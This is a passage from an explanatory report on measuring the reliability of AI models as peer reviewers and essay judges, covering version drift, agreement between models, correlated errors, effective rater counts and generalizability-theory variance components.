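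To compare models with people, Guo picked one of each paper's three human reviewers at random and measured how well that person's rating matched the average of the other two. Opus 5.5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.23 for the single reviewer. The correlations for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the single reviewer. The 95% intervals for all three differences just include zero, so the models' advantage is likely but not certain. A model can thus rank papers at least as well as a typical reviewer even though its accept-or-reject verdicts depend heavily on its version.

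### Swapping the critiques

A new version may be harsher because it finds more faults or because it gives a lower rating for the same faults. To separate these causes, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews and had each version rate both versions' critiques without seeing the paper. The table gives the share of ratings on the accept side for 79 papers.

| Author of the critique | Critique rated by Opus 4.6 | Critique rated by Opus 5.5 | Original review |
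|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% | 65% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Replacing Opus 4.6's critique with Opus 5.5's lowered the share by 28 points when Opus 4.6 did the rating and by 42 when Opus 5.5 did, an average of 35. Given the same critique, Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Opus 4.6 by an average of 14 points. The remaining 30 points of the drop came from the original reviews, in which Opus 4.6 rated papers far more generously than its critiques alone justified and Opus 5.5 only slightly more generously.

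GPT-6.1 Sol, as an outside rater, also had an acceptance rate 35 points lower for the newer critiques. The gap was still 24 points after GPT-6 Astra rewrote every critique in neutral language, so most of it came from the technical content. For the Gemini pair, acceptance fell 71 points on the main sample, and the critiques accounted for 51 of those points.

On the 22 papers for which Guo supplied both the paper and the critique, Opus 5.5 was harsher than Opus 4.6 by 14 points, so the claim that it is a more lenient rater does not hold when it is given the paper. In a system that derives scores from written critiques, replacing the model can therefore raise or lower scores, depending on what the model is given.

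### Three ways a scale can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a model's score for a document as

$$\text{score} = g(w \cdot z + c)$$

where $z$ stands for the model's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, $w$ for the weight it gives each, $c$ for its general leniency and $g$ for how it converts the total into a score. They tested three pairs of open-weight models on texts in the style of research proposals, derived from conference submissions, and found a different kind of change in each pair.

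If only $c$ changes, every document's score moves in the same direction and the ranking stays the same. Qwen 3.6 came closest to this, scoring about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5. Even so, switching versions replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, though rerunning one version would have replaced about 25%.

Changing the weights $w$ changes how documents rank. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so shifting every score by the same amount could not align the two models.

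If $g$ becomes too flat, the scores stop distinguishing between documents. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the number of defects it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the failure.

### Records and fixed documents

The simplest safeguard is to use a dated or otherwise fixed model name and to record it with the prompt, the settings and the client software. A fixed name works only while the provider keeps the model available. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so a new team could not repeat an older study that relied on them.

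Stored outputs are useful even after a model is no longer available. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models debate the quality of short answers. Their software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Because it saved the verdicts but not the raw text, they could not tell afterwards how much of the apparent gain from debate came from these errors.

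Rescoring a fixed set of documents at intervals shows whether the reviewer has changed. If the average score of new submissions falls, either the submissions have become worse or the model has become harsher. The fixed documents do not change, so a fall in their scores must come from the model or its setup. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this idea on chatbot answers and short summaries that people had already scored.

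Each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised an alarm in 75% of Li's sequences in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative starts with a stake of 1 and treats each rescoring as a bet that the gap between the model's scores and people's scores has changed. If nothing has changed, the expected stake stays at 1, so with an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however many checks are made. With a higher threshold to allow for several criteria, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trials.

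Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 calls before using it. A user should reject the version if more than half of its scores are identical or if it barely separates sound documents from flawed ones. If document rankings differ more between the two versions than between reruns of either version, the user should rescore everything or keep the old version. If the only problem is that pass-or-fail results differ by more than 10%, adjusting the scale is enough. Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing some of their data, so the limits are a starting point.

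The fixed documents must resemble current ones. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 52 points on random ICLR 2027 submissions but only 14 on 21 papers from the previous year that neither version said it recognised. A newer model may also have seen old public papers in training, so unpublished documents are safer. Given only the titles, Opus 5.5 correctly named the first author for 27 decided papers from ICLR 2026.

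### How exam boards handle drift

Human markers also drift as they tire or get used to the standard of the scripts. Exam boards in England include scripts already marked by senior examiners in each marker's work, and stop markers who stray too far from the agreed marks. They also set grade boundaries after marking, which can offset an overall change in the difficulty of the exam or the severity of the marking. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, has markers rescore answers from earlier years so that a change in marking isn't mistaken for a change in what pupils know.

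All three methods would work for models, but replacing one model with another can shift every document's score at once, whereas independent changes in many markers largely cancel out in the average mark. However, a user can run both versions of a model on the same documents in an afternoon, while an exam board cannot bring back last year's markers with their standards unchanged.

### Is harsher scoring an error or an improvement?

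Human ratings suggest that Opus 4.6 was too lenient and Opus 5.5 too strict. On the main sample, Opus 4.6's acceptance rate was 51 percentage points higher than the human reviewers' rate, and Opus 5.5's was 19 points lower. The newer version was closer to the human rate, but even a model that matched it exactly could accept the wrong papers.

The critiques provide some evidence of improvement. The rewritten critiques by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked them against 30 papers and found that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to find about twice as many real weaknesses. But real weaknesses can be trivial, and a reviewer that finds 20 small problems in every paper needs a different threshold from one that finds ten. Opus 5.5 also gave scores of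 1 or 2 to seven of 12 award-winning papers that it did not recognise, which suggests that it is harsh even on very good work.

A better test is whether the new version separates documents with known flaws from sound ones more clearly than the old version did. Zhang and Yang measured this separation as the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

| Change of model | Scores became | Gap before | Gap after |
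|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | more lenient | 1.88 | 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | stricter | 1.00 | 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | more lenient | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | stricter | 3.52 | 3.11 |

Stricter versions were not consistently better or worse. Qwen 3.5 had scored sound proposals too low, so more lenient scoring was an improvement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also found that severity shifted in all five of its version comparisons on essay scoring, but in no consistent direction.

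Researchers can run the same test on whole papers by planting errors in them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught 57 to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports that models reviewing 60 papers often quoted the planted wrong numbers but hardly lowered their scores. A new version could therefore write better critiques without scoring papers more accurately.

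The ICLR 2027 decisions, which as of 5 December 2026 were planned for release on 16 December, will provide another test. Guo has registered a plan to compare how often each version ranks an accepted paper above a rejected one. Since conference decisions are inconsistent, a small difference will mean little. If Opus 5.5 does clearly better, some of its harshness probably reflects better judgement. If the two versions do equally well, the 52-point drop is mainly a change of scale, which a new cutoff can correct.

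## Agreement between different models

Different models count as different reviewers, so agreement between them is inter-rater reliability. Models can differ in how severely they judge documents, how they rank them, or both.

### Severity and ranking

Suppose four models review the same 100 papers. Models A and B rank the papers identically, but A accepts 60 and B accepts 20. Models C and D each accept 30, with only 15 in common.

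| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 60 and 20 | 30 and 30 |
| Accepted by both | 20 | 15 |
| Percent agreement | 60% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | about 0.44, if scores are normally distributed |

Kappa is the same for both pairs, so readers need the acceptance rates to see that A and B differ in severity and the rank correlation to see that C and D rank the papers differently. Lowering B's cutoff until it accepts 60 papers would make A and B agree on every paper, but no change of cutoff would do the same for C and D.

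Real models disagree in both ways. In November 2026, Leysen and colleagues published the ratings that six AI reviewers gave the same 150 ICLR submissions on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reviewer | Average rating | Rated "weak accept" or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
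| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

Most of these reviewers gave a paper similar ratings each time they reviewed it. When the same model reviewed a paper twice, its ratings differed on average by 0.81 points in the least consistent setting and by less than 0.15 points in the most consistent ones. But the average ratings of Jev and Haiku are almost 4.5 points apart.

Kappa is nearly useless when models differ greatly in severity. Gemini 3.1 Pro would accept 99% of the papers and Haiku 7%. Even if they ranked all 150 papers identically, they would make the same decision on only about 8% of them, and kappa would be close to zero.

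The models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. If each model accepted its own top 27.4% of papers, ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate, its severity would not affect which papers it accepted. For normally distributed scores, two models with a correlation of 0.66 would share about 60% of their accepted papers. With a correlation of 0.15, they would share about 34%, little more than the 27% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the models used few rating levels and gave these ratings without writing a review first.

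The difference in severity between models may also depend on the paper's quality. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared models from three companies on conference papers. The OpenAI and Claude models rated rejected papers and posters much as people did, but rated papers chosen for talks lower than people did. Gemini was generally more generous, even to some rejected papers.

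Two models can also agree almost perfectly because neither distinguishes between papers. The two GPT models that each rated 23 of Guo's 24 papers a 2, for example, must have given the same rating to at least 22 of them. On a separate set of papers from ICLR 2026, Guo checked how often an accepted paper got a higher rating than a rejected one, counting ties as half. The figure was 49% for one model and 51% for the other, about what chance would produce. It rose to 66% and 72% when Guo used the models' percentile estimates instead, so both models could rank the papers to some degree even though their ratings didn't show it.

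### Four models on published articles

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had two proprietary and two open-weight models review 200 articles published that year in 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 recommended major revision or rejection. The share varied by model from 17.5% to 100%.

These two models disagreed on 82.5% of the articles. Their kappa is exactly zero because one of them gave every article the same verdict, so their agreement could not exceed chance.

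The range exaggerates how much the four models differed as a group. The most lenient and the harshest model wrote 235 of the 605 harsh reviews, so the other two wrote 370, which is 92.5% of their reviews. Three of the models were therefore harsh nearly all the time. Any two of those three must have agreed on at least 85% of the articles, so testing only them would have shown high agreement.

Hamroun counts the harsh reviews as errors because every article had already passed editorial review. That presumption is reasonable, but human referees also often ask for major changes, and some published articles need them. Reviews of the same published versions by new human referees would be a fairer standard.

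### Do models catch the same flaws?

When researchers plant a flaw in a paper, they know what a reviewer should find. Hamroun added one methodological or statistical flaw to each of the 200 articles, and the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% (34 flaws) to 60.5% (121 flaws). These rates alone don't show whether the models found the same flaws, since anywhere from none to all of the 34 could be among the 121.

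For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The other systems therefore found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

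*Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared which planted errors six review systems caught in astrophysics papers. Correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, and systems with similar detection rates often caught different errors.

These results favour using several models for someone who wants a list of possible problems. But the combined list would also include each model's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If each of eight models raised three mistaken objections that no other model raised, an author would have to answer 24 of them.

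A model can also catch an error without its score reflecting it. In *PaperAnchor*, reviews often quoted the planted wrong numbers, but these errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When the researchers removed the experiments and all the tables, a Claude Opus model's score fell by about 6 points, a Sonnet model's fell by about 2.5, and a Haiku model's did not fall at all. The models' scores could therefore agree closely on a paper with no evidence in it.

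With real papers, nobody knows how many flaws or good papers all the reviewers missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains, with an invented example, why overlap between reviewers gives only a limit. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions, and experts accept 120 of those. Among the acceptable papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone found 30, reviewer 2 alone found 30, and both found 6. If reviewers 1 and 2 worked independently, the number that everyone missed would be about

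$$\frac{30 \times 30}{6} = 150$$

If the reviewers tend to find the same papers, the overlap of 6 is larger than independent reviewers would produce, so the estimate of 150 acceptable papers is a minimum and the three reviewers found at most 44% of them. Experts could estimate the number of missed papers directly by reviewing a sample of the papers that nobody nominated, but this would take many reviews.

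### How shared mistakes raise agreement

Suppose each model's score is the paper's true quality plus an error, and quality and error both have a variance of 1. If two models' errors are unrelated, their scores correlate at 0.50. If their errors correlate at 0.3, perhaps because both models learned from similar text to overrate fashionable topics, their scores correlate at 0.65. The models agree more, although neither is more accurate.

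A panel with higher agreement can even measure quality less well. For eight models with unrelated errors, true quality accounts for 89% of the variation in their average scores. With errors that correlate at 0.3, it accounts for only 72%. But the Spearman–Brown formula, applied to the correlation of 0.65 between the second panel's scores, gives a reliability of 0.94, because it treats everything the models share as true score, including their shared mistakes.

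Studies of short texts show that models share mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked among the three wrong ones at random, the figure would be 33%. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors, so using the best model from each company does not ensure that their errors are independent.

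*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which Jev was confident but wrong. Three language models gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected from their general tendency to give those answers. When several models disagree with the same human label, the label may be wrong. That may be true of some of these cases, because most of the confident errors on texts with several human raters involved texts that the raters disagreed about.

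### The effective number of independent raters

Averaging scores from several models reduces their errors only to the extent that the errors differ. If each of $n$ models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors correlate at $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

For independent raters the term in brackets is 1, so the panel is as accurate as a smaller number of independent raters:

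$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Eight raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 2 raters | 4 raters | 8 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The last column is $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand models would be equivalent to no more than 3.3 independent raters, so adding one model with different errors may help more than adding ten similar ones.

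The $\rho$ in this formula is the correlation between errors, not between scores, and errors are hard to measure because nobody knows a paper's true quality. Researchers usually compare each model's score with the average of a few human scores, which is itself noisy. Suppose each model's errors have the same variance as true quality, and the noise in the human average does too, as is roughly the case with three reviews that each have a reliability of 0.25. If researchers subtract the same human average from every model's score, the models' apparent errors will correlate at 0.5 even if their real errors are unrelated. A correlation between models' errors is therefore hard to interpret without the same correlation for human reviewers, measured against the same kind of standard.

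### A panel of eight models

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of shared errors in reviews of papers. It compares human judgements of 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025 with those of up to eight models from different families. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the families were Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

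Together, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. If one model were as accurate as one person and people's errors were independent, the formula above would give a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between the models' errors. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because people's errors are correlated too.

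The panel also missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, even after Wei and colleagues pooled all eight reviews. This measure doesn't count valid points that only the models raised. People also miss much of what other people notice, so a human panel might have missed some of these weaknesses too.

The study followed the papers through four stages: independent review, the authors' rebuttal, discussion between reviewers, and the area chair's decision. The models' ratings moved closer together over these stages, but their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America reports that reading each other's reviews made the models' ratings more alike but no closer to human ratings. Similarly, discussion in human grant panels has produced agreement within each panel but not between panels.

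In another experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. When they read AI reviews, all nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 78% of the time to produce the 11.2% figure. Some dependence is unavoidable because all nine read the same reviews. The comparison also favors the human reviews, since the conference based its decisions on them.

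Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None of them both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores. Wei and colleagues still consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but advise against letting a panel of models score papers without a person involved.

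### Do AI reviews resemble one another?

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that the text of AI reviews also varied less than that of human reviews. They generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, converted each AI and human review to a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 if models wrote them and 0.81 if people did. For reviews of different papers, the average was 0.65 for GPT-5.1, 0.55 for Claude and 0.47 for people.

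Style explains part of this similarity. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no common phrase in the human reviews appeared in even 1%. But style is not the whole explanation, because the difference between AI and human reviews of the same paper became clearer when Baumann and colleagues looked only at the weaknesses and questions.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared individual criticisms. They split reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into separate points, which 45 scientists then assessed. The overlap was 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of people. These figures probably understate how much reviewers have in common, because they seem to be percentages of all possible pairings of a point from one review with a point from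 another. With nearly nine points per human review, a 3.1% overlap would mean that about a quarter of one person's points match something in another person's review, which fits the 25.8% that Kim and colleagues report separately.

The AI reviewers could list at most five points, while people could list as many as they liked. Two short lists of major problems tend to overlap more than two long lists that include minor ones, so the limit may explain some of the difference.

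The scores also suggest that models share something with each other that they don't share with people. In Baumann and colleagues' study, AI scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. Suppose that two human reviewers correlate at about 0.2, which is typical of first-round ratings at ICLR. If models and people had nothing in common except a sense of the paper's quality, the models would correlate with each other at only

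$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.20} \approx 0.11$$

The remaining 0.38 might come from a shared bias or from a real aspect of quality that people tend to miss. Kim and colleagues provide some support for the second possibility. They found that about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in any human review, and that experts often rated the AI reviewers' correct points as significant.

Other evidence suggests that models share biases. Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite the 60 papers without adding any experiments. The rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and scores rose with all three reviewing models. An author who finds a way to raise one model's scores can therefore expect it to work on other models, whereas appealing to one human reviewer's tastes may not work on the next reviewer.

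Baumann and colleagues argue that the errors of human reviewers with different backgrounds partly cancel out, while models' errors tend to go in the same direction. They are responding to the claim that AI reviewers are more consistent than people. Their argument is a good one against replacing a whole panel with models, though it depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate, and it doesn't apply to a single review.

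### One model compared with one person

Wei and colleagues found that a single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in written criticism, where one AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points a given human reviewer made, compared with 25.8% for another human reviewer.

*Style over Substance?* reports a similar result for 504 ICLR papers. Its measure is 1 minus the average distance between a reviewer's score and the average of the other human scores, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Human reviewers reached 0.835, while the models ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Like the average deviation in the grant studies, this measure does not show whether a reviewer can tell good papers from bad.

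The reply is compatible with the poor results for panels. In the formula for the effective number of raters, a single rater counts as 1 whatever the value of $\rho$, so correlated errors affect that number only when a panel has two or more models.

A conference could therefore lose little by replacing one of three human reviewers with a model. If the model is as accurate as a person and its errors are unrelated to the human reviewers' errors, the mixed panel is still equivalent to three independent reviewers. Three models whose errors correlate at 0.3 would be equivalent to only 1.9 independent reviewers.

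## Splitting the error by source with generalizability theory

A review can change with the run, the wording, the order, the version and the model. Results from separate studies of each cause can't be added up, because the studies used different documents and scales. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, measures several causes in one experiment. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), contrasts it with classical test theory, which puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory has a separate term for each source, so a user can see which source is largest and what would reduce it.

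### From facets to variance components

The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, here documents, and then chooses the facets. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the prompt wording, the model or the run. The researcher also has to decide which alternatives are acceptable, as Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial that applies the method to simulated ratings.

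The next step is to cross the facets, which means that every model reviews every document under every wording. If model A used only one wording and model B only another, a difference between their scores could come from the model or the wording. In a crossed design with several runs of each combination, the score of document $d$ under wording $w$ from model $m$ on run $r$ is

$$x_{dwmr} = \mu + \nu_d + \nu_w + \nu_m + \nu_{dw} + \nu_{dm} + \nu_{wm} + \nu_{dwm} + \nu_r$$

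Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and each $\nu$ is a deviation with its own variance, called a variance component.

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\sigma_d^2$ | Real differences between documents |
| $\sigma_w^2$, $\sigma_m^2$ | Differences in severity between wordings and between models |
| $\sigma_{dw}^2$, $\sigma_{dm}^2$ | How much wordings and models disagree about particular documents |
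| $\sigma_{wm}^2$ | How much a wording's effect on severity depends on the model |
| $\sigma_{dwm}^2$ | Reactions of one model to one document under one wording |
| $\sigma_r^2$ | Differences between runs, plus anything unexplained |

The researcher estimates the components by comparing the spread of different averages. Suppose for simplicity that there is only one wording, with $n_d$ documents, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs of each document-model combination. Analysis of variance gives a mean square for each effect, which measures its spread. The expected mean squares are as follows.

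| Effect | Expected mean square |
|---|---|
| Runs | $\sigma_r^2$ |
| Document by model | $\sigma_r^2 + n_r\sigma_{dm}^2$ |
| Models | $\sigma_r^2 + n_r\sigma_{dm}^2 + n_d n_r\sigma_m^2$ |
| Documents | $\sigma_r^2 + n_r\sigma_{dm}^2 + n_m n_r\sigma_d^2$ |

The mean square for runs estimates $\sigma_r^2$. Subtracting it from the mean square for document by model and dividing the difference by $n_r$ gives an estimate of $\sigma_{dm}^2$, and the other components follow in the same way. An estimate can be negative by chance, and researchers usually set it to zero. Mixed-model software gives the same answers for complete data and can also handle missing reviews.

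A researcher who runs each combination only once cannot separate run noise from the interaction of all the facets. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) has this limitation because it crossed 300 writers with two tasks and 24 versions of a trained essay scorer but collected only one score per combination.

### Projecting the reliability of other designs

Once the components are known, the researcher can project how reliable the average score would be with any number of wordings, models and runs. If a decision depends only on how documents rank, the error variance contains the components that can change their order:

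$$\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{dw}^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{dm}^2}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{dwm}^2}{n_w n_m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_w n_m n_r}$$

If the score itself matters, as with a fixed pass mark, differences in severity count too:

$$\sigma_{\text{abs}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{rel}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{wm}^2}{n_w n_m}$$

The generalizability coefficient, for rankings, and the dependability coefficient, for absolute scores, are then

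$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_{\text{rel}}^2}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_{\text{abs}}^2}$$

Both have the form of the intraclass correlation. Adding runs reduces only the last term of $\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2$, while adding models reduces every term with $n_m$ in the denominator, so a second model usually helps more than a second run.

### Fixed and random facets

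These formulas treat the models and wordings as random facets, meaning samples from larger sets. A facet is fixed if its conditions are the only ones of interest. If a journal will always use the same three models, their consistent responses to a document are part of what the journal wants to measure. The term $\sigma_{dm}^2/n_m$ then moves from the error to the true-score variance, severity differences between models drop out of the error, and both coefficients rise.

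The higher figure is correct only as a measure of how well the scores represent the verdict of those three models. It doesn't describe the scores another model would have given.

Review criteria raise the same choice. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, analyse 419 pupils' texts that two people rated on eight scales, such as vocabulary and spelling. The scales are fixed if they cover everything that matters about a text. They are random if they are a sample of the many scales someone could have written, and the scores are then less reliable as a measure of writing in general. A conference has to make the same decision about a review form with separate scores for soundness, clarity and novelty.

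### An audit of twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters*, which Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli completed in August 2026, applies the method to whole student essays. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses before collecting data. The twelve judges were six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and one Qwen model, all now at least a generation old. Each judge scored 2,377 essays three times at temperature 0.7, except for one Claude model that became unavailable before it could score the English essays. A 100-token output limit left the judges no room to write out their reasoning before scoring.

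Of the essays, 977 were practice answers in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Judges gave each one five sub-scores from 0 to 200, for a total out of 1,000. Each of these essays also had one human score from a public marking website. The other 1,400 were in English, from four sets in the public ASAP collection, and two trained raters had scored each one.

The judges differed greatly in severity. The most lenient, Llama 3.3, scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed this 219-point difference. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge was 15 to 33% of the scale. Because such a gap tends to be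 larger among 11 judges than between two people, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was about 8 to 15 times that of the trained raters.

Paraphrasing the rubric changed the ranking of judges by severity only a little in Portuguese, but more in English. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English. These values imply that, of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 judges, the paraphrase reversed the order of about 3 in Portuguese and 12 in English. A judge's severity on the English essays therefore depends partly on the rubric's wording.

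Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. It hardly affected severity, moving no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

All five version changes shifted severity by more than chance could explain.

| Change of model | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
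| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would be silent, with agreement between the judge and people staying the same, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change between Opus versions needed about 100 essays.

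### How reliable is one essay score?

The variance components for the Portuguese essays show where the differences between scores came from.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Rerun | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Suppose a school wants to compare essays on one topic, so that differences between topics do not matter. If it always uses the same judge, only rerun noise counts as error. The judge's lasting reactions to particular essays count as true score, and the reliability of one run is

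$$\frac{13{,}716 + 3{,}471}{13{,}716 + 3{,}471 + 1{,}877} \approx 0.90$$

Now suppose any of the twelve judges, or others like them, might have done the scoring. Severity and the judge's own reactions become errors, and the dependability of one score is

$$\frac{13{,}716}{13{,}716 + 4{,}048 + 245 + 3{,}471 + 1{,}877} \approx 0.59$$

Both calculations use the same scores. The 0.90 measures how well one run of a judge predicts that judge's average score, and the 0.59 measures how well it predicts the average score from all acceptable judges. A score from a randomly chosen judge has a standard error of 98 points out of 1,000, whereas variation between reruns alone would give a standard error of 43 points.

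| Design | Reviews per essay | Dependability | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 1 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| One judge, three runs | 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| One judge, unlimited runs | no limit | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Three judges, one run each | 3 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Seven judges, one run each | 7 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Running one judge three times raises dependability only from 0.59 to 0.62, while running three judges once each takes the same number of calls and raises it to 0.81. Even a perfectly repeatable judge could not exceed 0.64, so setting the temperature to zero would barely help. A single run is more reliable for rankings, because severity does not matter, but adding judges still helps more than adding runs. If the school always used the same three judges, the reliability of their average would be about 0.96.

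These coefficients depend on how much the essays differ. Sunkavalli stratified the essays by human score instead of drawing them purely at random, and thinks ordinary sampling would plausibly have produced more variation between them. It could also have produced less, because stratified samples often contain more very weak and very strong essays than a normal class does. The dependability of one score would fall from 0.59 to 0.42 if the true variance between essays were half as large, and rise to 0.74 if it were twice as large.

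The single figure for reruns is also an average, and rerun variance differed between judges by a factor of about six. The rerun figures for conference papers in *Style over Substance?* imply a similar range. A user whose model is noisier than average will gain more from reruns than the table suggests.

### Accuracy and calibration

The judges might all share a mistake, which the method would count as true score, so Sunkavalli also compared them with trained raters. For each set of English essays, the table gives the typical difference (root mean square) between the two trained raters, and the best judge's typical error, in points on that set's scale.

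| ASAP essay set | Two trained raters | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 2.74 | 2.63 |

The best of the 11 judges did better than a second trained rater on one of the four sets, even though picking the best judge favours the models. The models came closer to the second rater in how they ranked essays. Across the four sets, the best judges' scores correlated with the first trained rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, while the second rater's correlated with the first's at 0.62 to 0.77.

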